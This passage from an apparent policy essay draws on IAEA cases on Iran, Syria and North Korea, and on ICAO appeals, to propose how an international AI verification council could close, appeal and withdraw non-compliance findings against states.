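The six powers wanted the nuclear deal to go ahead, and the open file was an obstacle. The decision to close it was still defensible, because the research appeared to have ended years before and the deal gave inspectors much more access. The Independent reported that the American envoy, Henry Ensher, told the Board that it was not giving up the agency's ability to investigate new concerns. The resolution also preserved the agency's right to verify Iran's compliance and report to the Board, which is another reason the closure does not undermine the 2025 finding.

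In the same resolution, the Board decided that twelve earlier resolutions, including the finding of September 2005 and the referral of February 2006, would end once inspectors confirmed that Iran had carried out specified steps under the deal. Inspectors confirmed this in January 2016, so the first finding against Iran lasted a little over ten years.

The finding against Syria was long the usual example of one that never closed. Assad's successors wrote to the IAEA on 17 July 2026 about nuclear material they had discovered, according to Arms Control Today, and the IAEA's Board declared the case resolved 54 days later. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) shows that in the meantime Syria supplied the accounting reports and design information for the reactor, fuel plant and fuel store that Assad's government had hidden.

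The Board did not wait for every laboratory result, although in March Australia's mission to the UN in Vienna had wanted the case to stay on the agenda until all outstanding questions were resolved. The resolution, which The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities* attributes to Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia, asks the Director General to report any further developments, so the Board will hear about any unexpected result from a pending sample. The Nordic and Baltic States (2026) argued that the outcome showed the Board had been right to keep the case open. That is fair, although the Board's persistence achieved little until Assad fell.

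The Board has never closed its 1993 and 2003 findings on North Korea, which has not admitted inspectors since 2009. Its June 2025 finding on Iran is also still open. According to Arms Control Today, President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement. This second finding against Iran may therefore end in a negotiated agreement, as the first did.

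Governments would probably close many AI disputes in the same way, because the evidence would disappear sooner. If Southland had deleted its logs and replaced its chips, even full cooperation could not show what the old chips had done. An agreement could require the closing resolution to list the unanswered questions and the kind of new evidence that would reopen the case. This would prevent Southland from presenting the closure as proof of innocence and Northland from reopening the case with evidence the council had already seen.

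### Appeals and withdrawn findings

A government that thinks a finding is wrong has few ways to challenge it. Arbitrators cannot review the IAEA Board's conclusion that the agency is unable to rule out diversion, and the MIRI agreement provides no appeal. The accused government can ask the Board to reconsider, but would need the votes of governments that have already ruled against it. The Board could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, with the UN General Assembly's permission, but it has never done so.

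Under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization rules on disputes between members. Members may not vote on their own disputes, and the loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice. Qatar complained to the council after Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to its aircraft. In 2018 the four countries appealed against the council's decision that it could hear the complaint. The Court rejected the appeal two years later, but the council had still not ruled on the closure itself when the countries settled in January 2021.

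The Chicago Convention suspends many council decisions during an appeal. In an AI agreement, the same rule would let a disputed run finish long before the judges ruled. A pause should instead stay in force during the appeal, and the appeal should be quick to protect the operator. For example, three neutral experts could have 14 days to decide whether the evidence justified the pause.

The International Court of Justice can revise a judgment if a party later discovers a decisive fact that neither it nor the Court knew about at the time. The party must apply within six months of the discovery and within ten years of the judgment. An AI agreement could adopt a similar rule, which would help an operator that recovered a lost log.

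No arms control body appears to have withdrawn a finding because it was mistaken. The Board's 2026 resolution on Syria "terminated" the 2011 decision, according to The New Region's *IAEA ends Syria's nuclear non-compliance case* (2026). But the Director General's report had confirmed that the 2011 finding was accurate, as the Nordic and Baltic States pointed out. The 2015 resolution on Iran likewise ended the effect of the earlier resolutions without retracting them.

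This is partly because the IAEA Board has made few findings, and the evidence for them has held up. The serious mistakes, such as those over yellow rain and Iraq, were accusations by governments. An AI council might make more mistakes, since its evidence would often be statistical and its deadlines short. It would need one procedure for closing a finding once the accused country had remedied the violation, and another for withdrawing a finding that was wrong. When it withdraws a finding, the council should have to publish the cause of the error and compensate the operator.
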